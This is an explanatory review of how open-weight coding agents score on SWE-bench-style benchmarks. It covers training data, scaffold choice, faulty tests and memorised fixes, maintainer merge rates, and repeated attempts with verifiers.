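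Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether training tasks are real or artificial. *SWE-smith* and *SERA* both rely on artificial ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) argues that real issues work better, because a student trained on SWE-Gym, a smaller set of real issues, slightly outperformed one trained on SWE-smith. That result may reflect SWE-smith's bugs more than a weakness of artificial tasks in general. When Shen and colleagues compared equal numbers of trajectories from the same teacher, training on SERA's artificial tasks led to a score of 30.0%, compared with 25.3% for SWE-smith's.

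The teachers also changed from closed models, as in SWE-smith, to open-weight ones, as in SERA and SWE-Hero. An open-weight teacher can run on the researchers' own machines and shows its full reasoning, which closed providers often hide. Each strong open-weight release could therefore help train the next set of smaller models. In Ludwig and colleagues' comparison, the best 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 61.4%, and SWE-Hero matched it with fine-tuning alone. But this kind of fine-tuning needs a stronger teacher, and Shen and colleagues expect that the best models may have to rely on reinforcement learning to improve further.

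### The released models

Over the same period, companies released open-weight models with rising scores on SWE-bench Verified. The table lists these scores, starting with SWE-Llama, which answered a single prompt without a loop. Devstral comes from the French company Mistral, GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, and MiniMax from the Chinese company of the same name.

| Model | Released | Resolve rate | Scaffold | Attempts | Source of the figure |
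|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Llama 13B | 2023 | 1.2% | None (retrieval) | One | SWE-Llama's developers, listed by Wei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 42.0% | Agentless | One patch chosen from several | DeepSeek, listed by Wei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 49.2% | Agentless | One patch chosen from several | DeepSeek, listed by Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 34.4% | OpenHands | One | SWE-bench leaderboard, listed by Yang and colleagues |
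| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2025 | 69.6% | OpenHands | One | Listed by Ludwig and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2025 | 57.4% | SWE-agent, 64,000 tokens | One, averaged over three runs | Run by Shen and colleagues |
| Devstral Small 2 | 2025 | 59.1% | SWE-agent, 64,000 tokens | One, averaged over three runs | Run by Shen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2026 | 71.3% | OpenHands | One | Listed by Ludwig and colleagues |
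| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | 80.2% | OpenHands | One | Listed by Ludwig and colleagues |

The safest comparisons are between rows with the same scaffold. In OpenHands, scores rise from 34.4% for Qwen3-235B to 80.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 in about a year. Even this comparison needs some caution, because OpenHands itself changed during that time and the list from Ludwig and colleagues doesn't separate their own runs from figures published by developers.

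Comparing models across scaffolds can be very misleading. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the newer Qwen3-235B, but it was run with Agentless, which generated several patches and selected one, while Qwen3-235B had a single attempt. Context limits also affect scores. In Shen and colleagues' runs, Devstral Small 2 scored 50.0% with 32,000 tokens and 59.1% with 64,000, and they list a score of 68.0% with 256,000. Two reports on the same weights could therefore differ by 18 points. Epoch AI had found that scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were similarly sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

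### What the new weights contributed

Much of the improvement came from training new weights rather than building better scaffolds around old ones. SWE-agent was already a strong scaffold when Yang and colleagues tested it. Paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was the best open-source solution on SWE-bench at the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still resolved only 6.8% of issues with it before training, compared with 40.2% after.

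Other projects saw similar gains. Qwen3-32B scored 24.4%, and SERA-32B, which was trained from it, scored 49.5% with the same context limit of 32,000 tokens. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports an increase from 22.0% to 64.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training methods also improved between projects that used the same starting model. SWE-Gym's developers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 trajectories and reached 20.6% in OpenHands. SWE-Hero, trained from the same model, reached 62.2% in OpenHands, although its developers also extended the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

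Ludwig and colleagues also compare models' scores with and without permission to run code. The difference indicates how much this tool helps models that use it competently.

| Model | Without running code | Running code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 10.7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 14.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 69.6% | 10.2 points |
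| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7% | 62.2% | 4.5 points |

The table shows that the models could resolve more than half of the issues without testing anything. They could still search and edit files in the restricted condition, so the table doesn't measure the scaffold's whole contribution.

Scaffolds also contributed indirectly, by producing the agent behaviour that models were trained to imitate. Every trajectory in SWE-smith and SERA came from SWE-agent, and every one in SWE-Hero came from OpenHands. The student models learned the commands and conventions of a particular scaffold and were then evaluated in the same one. Training thus built into the weights part of what SWE-agent's designers had tried to achieve with short commands and helpful error messages. Scaffold design could still matter a great deal for models without such training. GPT-4o, for example, scored 23.0% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in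 Agentless.

### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

A serious objection to these numbers is that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures what it should. OpenAI, which produced this subset of SWE-bench in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138.

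The most common defect was a test that required details missing from the issue. In one pylint problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. Other tests check for features the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy problem came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the problem description covers only one.

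These defects lower the score of a model that has not already seen the solutions. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without luck or prior knowledge, a model with neither could score at most about 84%. A score of 80.2% would then mean solving nearly every sound problem. Some of the 82 are probably very hard rather than impossible, so 84% isn't a firm limit, but high scores still deserve more suspicion than low ones.

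Memorised fixes can raise scores, and they help most on problems with faulty tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. In further experiments, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some original fixes or details of the issue text from memory.

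All three of those models are closed. Open-weight models probably saw much of the same public code, but OpenAI's tests don't show how much of it they remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* notes that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make competitors, especially open models, look better. Even so, the faulty tests and reproduced fixes are documented. Epoch AI previously estimated SWE-bench Verified's error rate at 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

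Memorisation is a bigger problem when comparing different releases than when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. MiniMax-M2.5 may have been trained on more SWE-bench fixes than DeepSeek-V3 was, which would raise its score without making it a better programmer. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the same original training before and after the SWE-smith fine-tuning, and the new training data excluded SWE-bench's 12 projects, so newly memorised fixes are an unlikely explanation for the 33-point gain. Fine-tuning could still have made old memories more useful, since a model that has learned to edit files can apply a fix it had already memorised.

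The other training projects give less complete protection. Shen and colleagues gave their teacher model pull requests from SWE-bench Verified as examples of style, though they state that the training data contain no information about the benchmark's issues or solutions. An agent can also find the answer during the test if the repository's later history is still available. Ludwig and colleagues removed that history but couldn't establish whether many of the results they compared against used the same safeguard.

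OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some of those tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, so defects can raise a score as well as lower it.

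### Patches that maintainers would merge

Passing even a sound test is weak evidence that a project would want the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches written by five closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI and judge whether their projects would want them. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The main analysis covered patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

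Maintainers don't always agree with each other's decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' merge rates by this baseline, so a model with mergeable patches for 34% of issues would receive an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' passing patches. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark score.

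Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The models could not respond to the reviews, as a human contributor normally would, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. METR thinks better prompts and other elicitation could probably fix many of the patches' problems.

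The study found weak evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year. This difference in growth shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released. Both measures rose over the period, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Applying the same discount to open-weight models would be a guess, because the gap between passing and mergeable code depends on the model. GPT-5's patches had substantially more code quality problems than those from Anthropic's models. Training on test results alone doesn't directly reward following a project's style. SERA's vague instructions often led its teacher model to reorganise or document code as well as fix bugs, which might help, but Shen and colleagues evaluated the resulting models primarily on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't score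 style.

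## How much does the choice of scaffold change the score of the same open weights?

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same weights can move a score hardly at all, or by an amount similar to the 33 points that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained from fine-tuning within a single scaffold. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported a difference of up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Later studies report differences from under one point to more than 24, depending on the models, tasks and scaffolds they compare.

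### A plain scaffold for every model

Most of these studies include mini-SWE-agent, the shell-only scaffold that the maintainers of SWE-bench use to compare models. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold like this usually good enough for comparisons, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. But measuring the most a model can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two approaches can give very different scores for the same weights, and the widest gap on record is for an OpenAI model.

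### The two scores of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, resolved 62.4% and 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b scored 26%. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026), a paper on training coding agents, also lists 26%.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examines the leaderboard's logs for the cause. The model had tried 860 times to call `apply_patch`, a tool that mini-SWE-agent doesn't have. Mavrin attributes these calls to training rather than hallucination, because `apply_patch` is one of OpenAI's own built-in tools. The failed calls stopped when Mavrin added a version of the tool from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

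OpenAI had not disclosed all the tools behind its scores, so Mavrin inferred them by giving the model passages of reasoning from earlier runs, defining no tools, and recording which ones it tried to call anyway. The model's own descriptions were unreliable. When asked to list its tools for browsing code, it named more than 170, most of which it never used. Mavrin kept the few that appeared in both the descriptions and the actual calls, along with a tool for running shell commands. Those few listed directories, searched, opened files and applied patches.

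The position of the tool definitions in the prompt also affected how reliably the model called the tools. When the definitions were in the system message, the first part of the prompt, the model listed the directory in 98.6% of tests that asked it to explore a codebase, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined. When the same definitions were in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation puts them, the model did not call the tools reliably.

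The other obstacle was the message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers. Hosting software usually converts Harmony into a more common chat format, which can distort the output, so Mavrin modified mini-SWE-agent to read and write Harmony directly. In this scaffold, gpt-oss-20b resolved 60.4% of the issues at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort, nearly matching OpenAI's 60.7% and 53.2%.

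OpenAI's score for the smaller model was therefore achievable with open-source software. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is less direct, because Mavrin did not rerun it. Mavrin also changed the tools and the format together, so their separate effects are unknown. In addition, Mavrin reran high-effort attempts that had overflowed the context window.

Reasoning effort may also explain part of the gap. On SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that keeps collecting new issues, high effort nearly doubled gpt-oss-120b's resolve rate. If the 26% came from a run at standard effort, a similar gain would raise it to about 50% with the same tools. Mavrin's claim that an unsuitable scaffold accounts for all 36 points is therefore too strong.

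Other independent results are also far below OpenAI's. Vals AI, which runs its own benchmarks, also used mini-SWE-agent and got 33.6%. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* has results for the same model in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi.

| Scaffold for gpt-oss-120b | Evaluator | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | OpenAI | 62.4% |
| Claude Code | Red Hat | 37.6% |
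| mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI | 33.6% |
| OpenCode | Red Hat | 32.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench | 26.0% |
| Pi | Red Hat | 23.4% |

The two mini-SWE-agent results differ by almost 8 points, so settings other than the scaffold also affect the score. Evaluators also leave out different tasks when some will not run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, but Epoch AI expects these omissions to have a negligible effect.

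gpt-oss is an extreme case of a more common problem. Mavrin notes that Devstral Small 2 scored 68% in its developer's scaffold and 56.4% on the SWE-bench leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of tool use, between its own interface and the standard chat format. A scaffold that treats all models identically can still put some at a disadvantage if their developers trained them with different tools or messages.

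### Seven scaffolds around three models

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose scaffolds, such as OpenClaw, which are designed for everyday computer tasks as well as programming. It ran seven scaffolds with three models on 350 real issues in eight groups of programming languages. Each scaffold-model pair ran on every issue three times, for a total of 22,050 attempts, with the same task prompt and a one-hour limit per issue.

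GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from developers that publish their models' weights. Alibaba sells Qwen 3.6-flash as a hosted model, but it is probably a version of the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or a close relative, because Zheng and colleagues cite that model's announcement as their source for it. The table gives the resolve rates, along with the cost of a full run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

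| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Cost (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% | $36 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% | $50 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% | $99 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% | $41 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% | $78 |
| GenericAgent, rewritten automatically | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% | $13 |
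| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% | $12 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models, and 10.2 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Much of each gap comes from GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to use few tokens. Without its two versions, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, still the largest of the three, 4.4 for GLM 5.1 and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

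For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran eleven closed and open-weight models in OpenClaw, and the models' scores ranged from 48.6% to 78.0%, a spread of 29.4 points. A poor choice of scaffold could thus lower Qwen 3.6-flash's score by almost as much as the gap between the best and worst of those models.

Cost varied more than success between scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ZeroClaw cost more than eight times as much as GenericAgent for a gain of under 5 points. It also cost more than Hermes Agent and succeeded less often. Costs differed partly because some scaffolds could more often reuse text that the provider had already processed, which is billed at a lower price.

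The largest effect in the study came from how the scaffold delivered the answer. In a minimal set-up, OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 had to write its patch as text, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code. The resolve rate was 19.3%. In the full set-up, the model edited files and the evaluation software generated the patch from the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of patches then failed to apply, and the resolve rate rose by about 52 points to 71.2%. Malformed patches had also held back the much weaker models of 2023.

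### Weak and strong models in two scaffolds

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more elaborate open-source scaffold, to see how the scaffold's effect changes as models improve. It tested five DeepSeek models and five Qwen models, all in non-thinking mode (without extended reasoning). The paper describes both families as open-weight, but the Qwen models are all Max and Plus versions, several of which are closed because Alibaba offered them only as a service. The DeepSeek series is better evidence here because its weights are public.

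On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, using OpenCode instead of mini-SWE-agent made little difference for DeepSeek-R1, helped the next models more, and made almost no difference for the newest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 34.3% of the issues with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two issues. The table gives averages per issue, with the mini-SWE-agent figure first and the OpenCode figure second.

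| Model | Steps | Tool calls | Input tokens (millions) | Gain from OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 / 9 | 16 / 8 | 0.13 / 0.15 | Little |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 / 36 | 15 / 35 | 0.10 / 1.16 | Larger |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59 / 75 | 57 / 74 | 1.00 / 2.87 | Larger |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 / 89 | 72 / 101 | 1.69 / 2.80 | Larger |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 / 32 | 60 / 70 | 1.86 / 1.18 | 0.6 points |

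In Hu and colleagues' interpretation, a model below some threshold of ability cannot make use of a complex scaffold, while a strong one solves many issues with only a shell. The step counts may explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1 stopped after about nine steps in OpenCode, too few for much work on a codebase. DeepSeek-V3 more than doubled its steps and read eleven times as much input, so part of its gain may have come from working longer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed half as many steps in OpenCode because it made several tool calls at once. It also used about a third fewer input tokens, so the scaffold saved money even though it barely changed the score.

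The Qwen series had no such middle peak. OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 for Qwen3.7-Max.

The pattern reversed on larger and less familiar tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an entire program from scratch to match the behavior of a reference version it can run, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, consistently did better in OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require an agent to use existing codebases for varied practical goals, models from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.6-Max onward did better in OpenCode. The weaker models could not make good use of the extra tools on either benchmark.

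Fixing an issue usually means changing a few functions in a few files, which a capable model can do with a shell. Developers have also focused heavily on such tasks, and Hu and colleagues suspect that training on them has made newer models less dependent on the scaffold for this work. Rebuilding a program requires the agent to organise much more work, so a scaffold can help more, provided the model can follow its procedures.

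### Which parts of a scaffold help

Hu and colleagues then built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent whose components can be switched on one at a time, and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. With mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88. The table lists the point changes from those scores and the change in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input tokens.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max | Input tokens (DeepSeek) |
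|---|---|---|---|
| Structured file tools | +3.54 | +4.57 | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +4.46 | +5.91 | −10% |
| Context compression | −3.85 | −4.86 | −77% |
| All components | +6.21 | +7.37 | +7% |

The structured tools read, write and edit files and find them by name. The task-specific subagents studied how the reference program behaves, compared the new program with it, and reviewed the work before submission. General subagents, with roles such as architecture design and test generation, lowered the scores of both models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they also raised the number of tool calls by 83% and input tokens by 52%. A to-do list brought small gains. Written procedures that the model could load when needed also helped, more so with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

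The successful subagents seem to have improved how the model investigated the reference program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran it 43 times and passed 68.2%. With the calendar program calcurse, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before writing its own version, and passed 61.7% of the tests. In NanoHarness, those figures rose to 45 runs and 75.2%. These are two selected examples, but the broader counts also include fewer cases of very little or very heavy probing.

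However, the gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the subagents' jobs closely match ProgramBench and most programming work has no finished program to compare against.

Context compression saved long outputs to disk, shortened older messages and, if the record was still too long, had a model summarise it. Hu and colleagues think this removed requirements and details that the agent needed later. The agent also took far fewer steps (54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so it may have stopped before finishing the work. In SWE-agent, collapsing older output had helped GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks and compression methods differed, but newer models can also handle much longer inputs, so a feature that helped older models may hinder newer ones.

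The full NanoHarness came within about 2 points of OpenCode and Claude Code with both models, even though it included the compression and the general subagents, which each hurt performance on their own. A few additions to a plain loop therefore provided most of the benefit of the full products. A version without the two harmful components might do better, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

### Three models near the ceiling

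In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold had almost no effect on accuracy. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models at their highest thinking settings in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, with 50 minutes per task. Pi and OpenCode have structured tools for reading, searching and editing, while mini-SWE-agent has only a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. The numbers in brackets show how many of a subset of 51 hard tasks were solved.

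| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

GLM-5.3's scores differed by about one point across scaffolds, which chance could easily explain. For Kimi K3, the only statistically significant difference was 1.7 points between Pi and OpenCode (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence because the study made nine such comparisons. Inkling clearly did worse in Pi, scoring 5.8 points lower than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode.

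Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Almost all of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

The 0.29% is easy to misread. It compares the variance of the average scores in the three scaffolds with the variance of single pass-or-fail results, which is p(1 − p) for an overall success rate p. The three models together averaged 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent, 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode, and p was 93.9%. The calculation is therefore roughly:

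0.00016 / (0.939 × 0.061) ≈ 0.3%

A scaffold can change a model's score a lot and still account for little of the variance. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Qwen 3.6-flash scored from 38.5% to 62.8% depending on the scaffold, but the same calculation attributes only about 2.7% of the variance to the scaffold.

Scores near the ceiling also limit the differences the study could detect. In mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 failed only 4.4% of the tasks and Kimi K3 only 2.5%, so a better scaffold could have added at most that much. The best closed agent resolved 99.4%. Averaging over the models also hides larger differences for Inkling, especially on the 51 hard tasks, where it solved 21 (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode. The size of that gap is uncertain with so few tasks, but it is closer to the larger differences in *Claw-SWE-Bench* than to 0.3%.

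GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with just a shell as with structured tools. Their scores were too close to the ceiling to show much improvement, but a serious loss would still have been visible, so this is good evidence that they don't need more than a shell for this kind of task. The ceiling isn't the only reason for small differences, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two scores were within a point of each other at about 34%.

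The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use, though only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold. For all three models, runs that included tests after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, after adjusting for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run.

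### Why the effect varies

How hard the task is for the model explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A better scaffold helps little when a model fails almost every task. Without fine-tuning, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored little higher in mini-SWE-agent (9.0%, according to Han and colleagues) than in SWE-agent. A model that already solves nearly every task also has little to gain. Scaffolds can help most between these extremes, and a harder benchmark can move a strong model back into that range, as ProgramBench did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

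A model's score also depends on how well the scaffold fits its training. The strength of gpt-oss does not explain why it could resolve about 60% of issues in a suitable scaffold but did badly in several others. Red Hat's SWE-bench Verified results for other open-weight models, mostly run in compressed versions that need less memory, also suggest that fit matters.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
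|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.4% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 63.2% | 54.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 47.2% | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 11.8% | 31.8% | 23.2% |

No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Code scored highest with Gemma 4 but lowest, by a wide margin, with Mistral Small 4, which solved almost three times as many issues in OpenCode. The weakest model again had the largest gap between scaffolds, but the order of the scaffolds would be hard to predict from a model's strength alone.

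The table omits Qwen3.8-27B, which Red Hat lists at 94.0% in OpenCode and 63.2% in Pi. SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests, so 94% is suspiciously high for any model that has not seen the fixes. The 31-point gap may therefore come from memorised or leaked solutions in some runs, and it is not safe to attribute it to OpenCode.

The reported gap also depends on which scaffolds a study tests. Adding more scaffolds can widen the gap between best and worst but can't narrow it, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested seven, compared with two or three in the studies by Hu and Dan and their colleagues. The gap also measures how much a user could lose by choosing the worst scaffold, which is usually more than a user of a reasonable scaffold would gain by switching to the best.

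Users can also adapt a scaffold to their model, and a model can do some of this work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read GenericAgent's code, scores and logs and produced a revised version in about eight minutes, for less than $0.10. Testing the revision on all 350 issues cost about $13. The revision raised the score by 3.4 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 2.8 with GLM 5.1 and 6.6 with Qwen 3.6-flash, neither of which was used to produce it. Zheng and colleagues used the same issues to guide the changes and to measure their effect, so the gains on new issues could be smaller. The revised scaffold also still scored well below Hermes Agent with all three models.

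## What do many attempts and automatic selection add, and what do they cost?

A user can also run the same model and scaffold several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same issue rarely proceed the same way, and one may succeed where the other failed. Some scores in earlier sections came from selecting among many patches, 40 for Agentless and 500 for the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained. The benefit depends on how often an attempt is correct and on whether the correct one can be identified.

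### Counting successes over several attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k from those. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this consistently gives values that are too low. Its unbiased estimator, which works for any k up to n, is:

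pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no success. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts at an issue pass. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The obvious method, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, would give 67.2%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

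### 250 attempts at every issue

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts alone improve an open-weight model's results. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite in Moatless Tools, an open-source scaffold for searching and editing codebases. Each attempt was a complete, independent trajectory. The model resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one passing patch for 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 43%.

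The increase is large but slow. Going from 1 attempt to 250 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added about 5 points on average. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have been enough to solve 58% of them, and 250 would have solved practically everything:

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58

1 − 0.841²⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁹

The model actually solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts. The formula fails here because the issues are not equally hard. An average of 15.9% can combine issues that the model solves nearly every time with others that it almost never solves, and extra attempts add very little on either kind.

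The 44% of issues that stayed unsolved explain only part of the shortfall. If the model had an equal chance of solving each of the other issues, that chance would be about 28% per attempt, and five attempts would have solved 45% of the whole set. The measured figure was 29.6%, so the model must have had a very low success rate on many of the issues it eventually solved.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance falls much more slowly if enough of them have success rates close to zero. The paper tested this on mathematics problems and on attempts to get harmful answers from models, but the reasoning applies equally to software issues.

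Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve describes most of their results, where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a / kᵇ)

A curve through the SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts has a ≈ 1.84 and b ≈ 0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%, and about 65% for 1,000 attempts, only about 9 points more than for 250. The 1,000-attempt figure is extrapolated from two points, and this type of curve fitted some of the other benchmarks poorly.

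Repeated attempts also give a bad patch more chances to pass by luck. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests sometimes gave different results for the same patch. In two of these issues, this happened because patches didn't impose an order on Python sets, which have no fixed order. Brown and colleagues found similar results when they excluded all the issues with inconsistent tests, so this kind of luck doesn't explain the rise to 56%.

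### Finding the correct attempt

Reaching 56% requires a way to identify the passing patch, and this experiment used the benchmark's hidden tests. A maintainer with a new bug has no such tests. Submitting one of the 250 patches at random would succeed 15.9% of the time on average, the same rate as generating only one patch.

Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts can produce correct answers that selection methods fail to pick. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer competition mathematics questions up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting the most common answer, the answer another model scored highest, and a mixture of both. With the method that improved most, the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Selecting the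 most common answer fails when the correct one appears only once in a thousand attempts.

Code offers more to go on, because a program can run it and each patch comes with a trajectory. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used trajectories to train a verifier, a model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. They took 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful ones and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to answer YES or NO after reading one. An attempt's score is the probability of YES relative to both answers:

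score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt. With 16 attempts, it produced at least one passing patch for 42.8% of the issues, and the patch the verifier chose passed for 32.0%. A verifier trained only on trajectories from closed models levelled off at around 22%, while one also trained on the agent's own trajectories reached 27% with eight attempts. A verifier probably needs training examples of the kinds of mistakes its agent makes.

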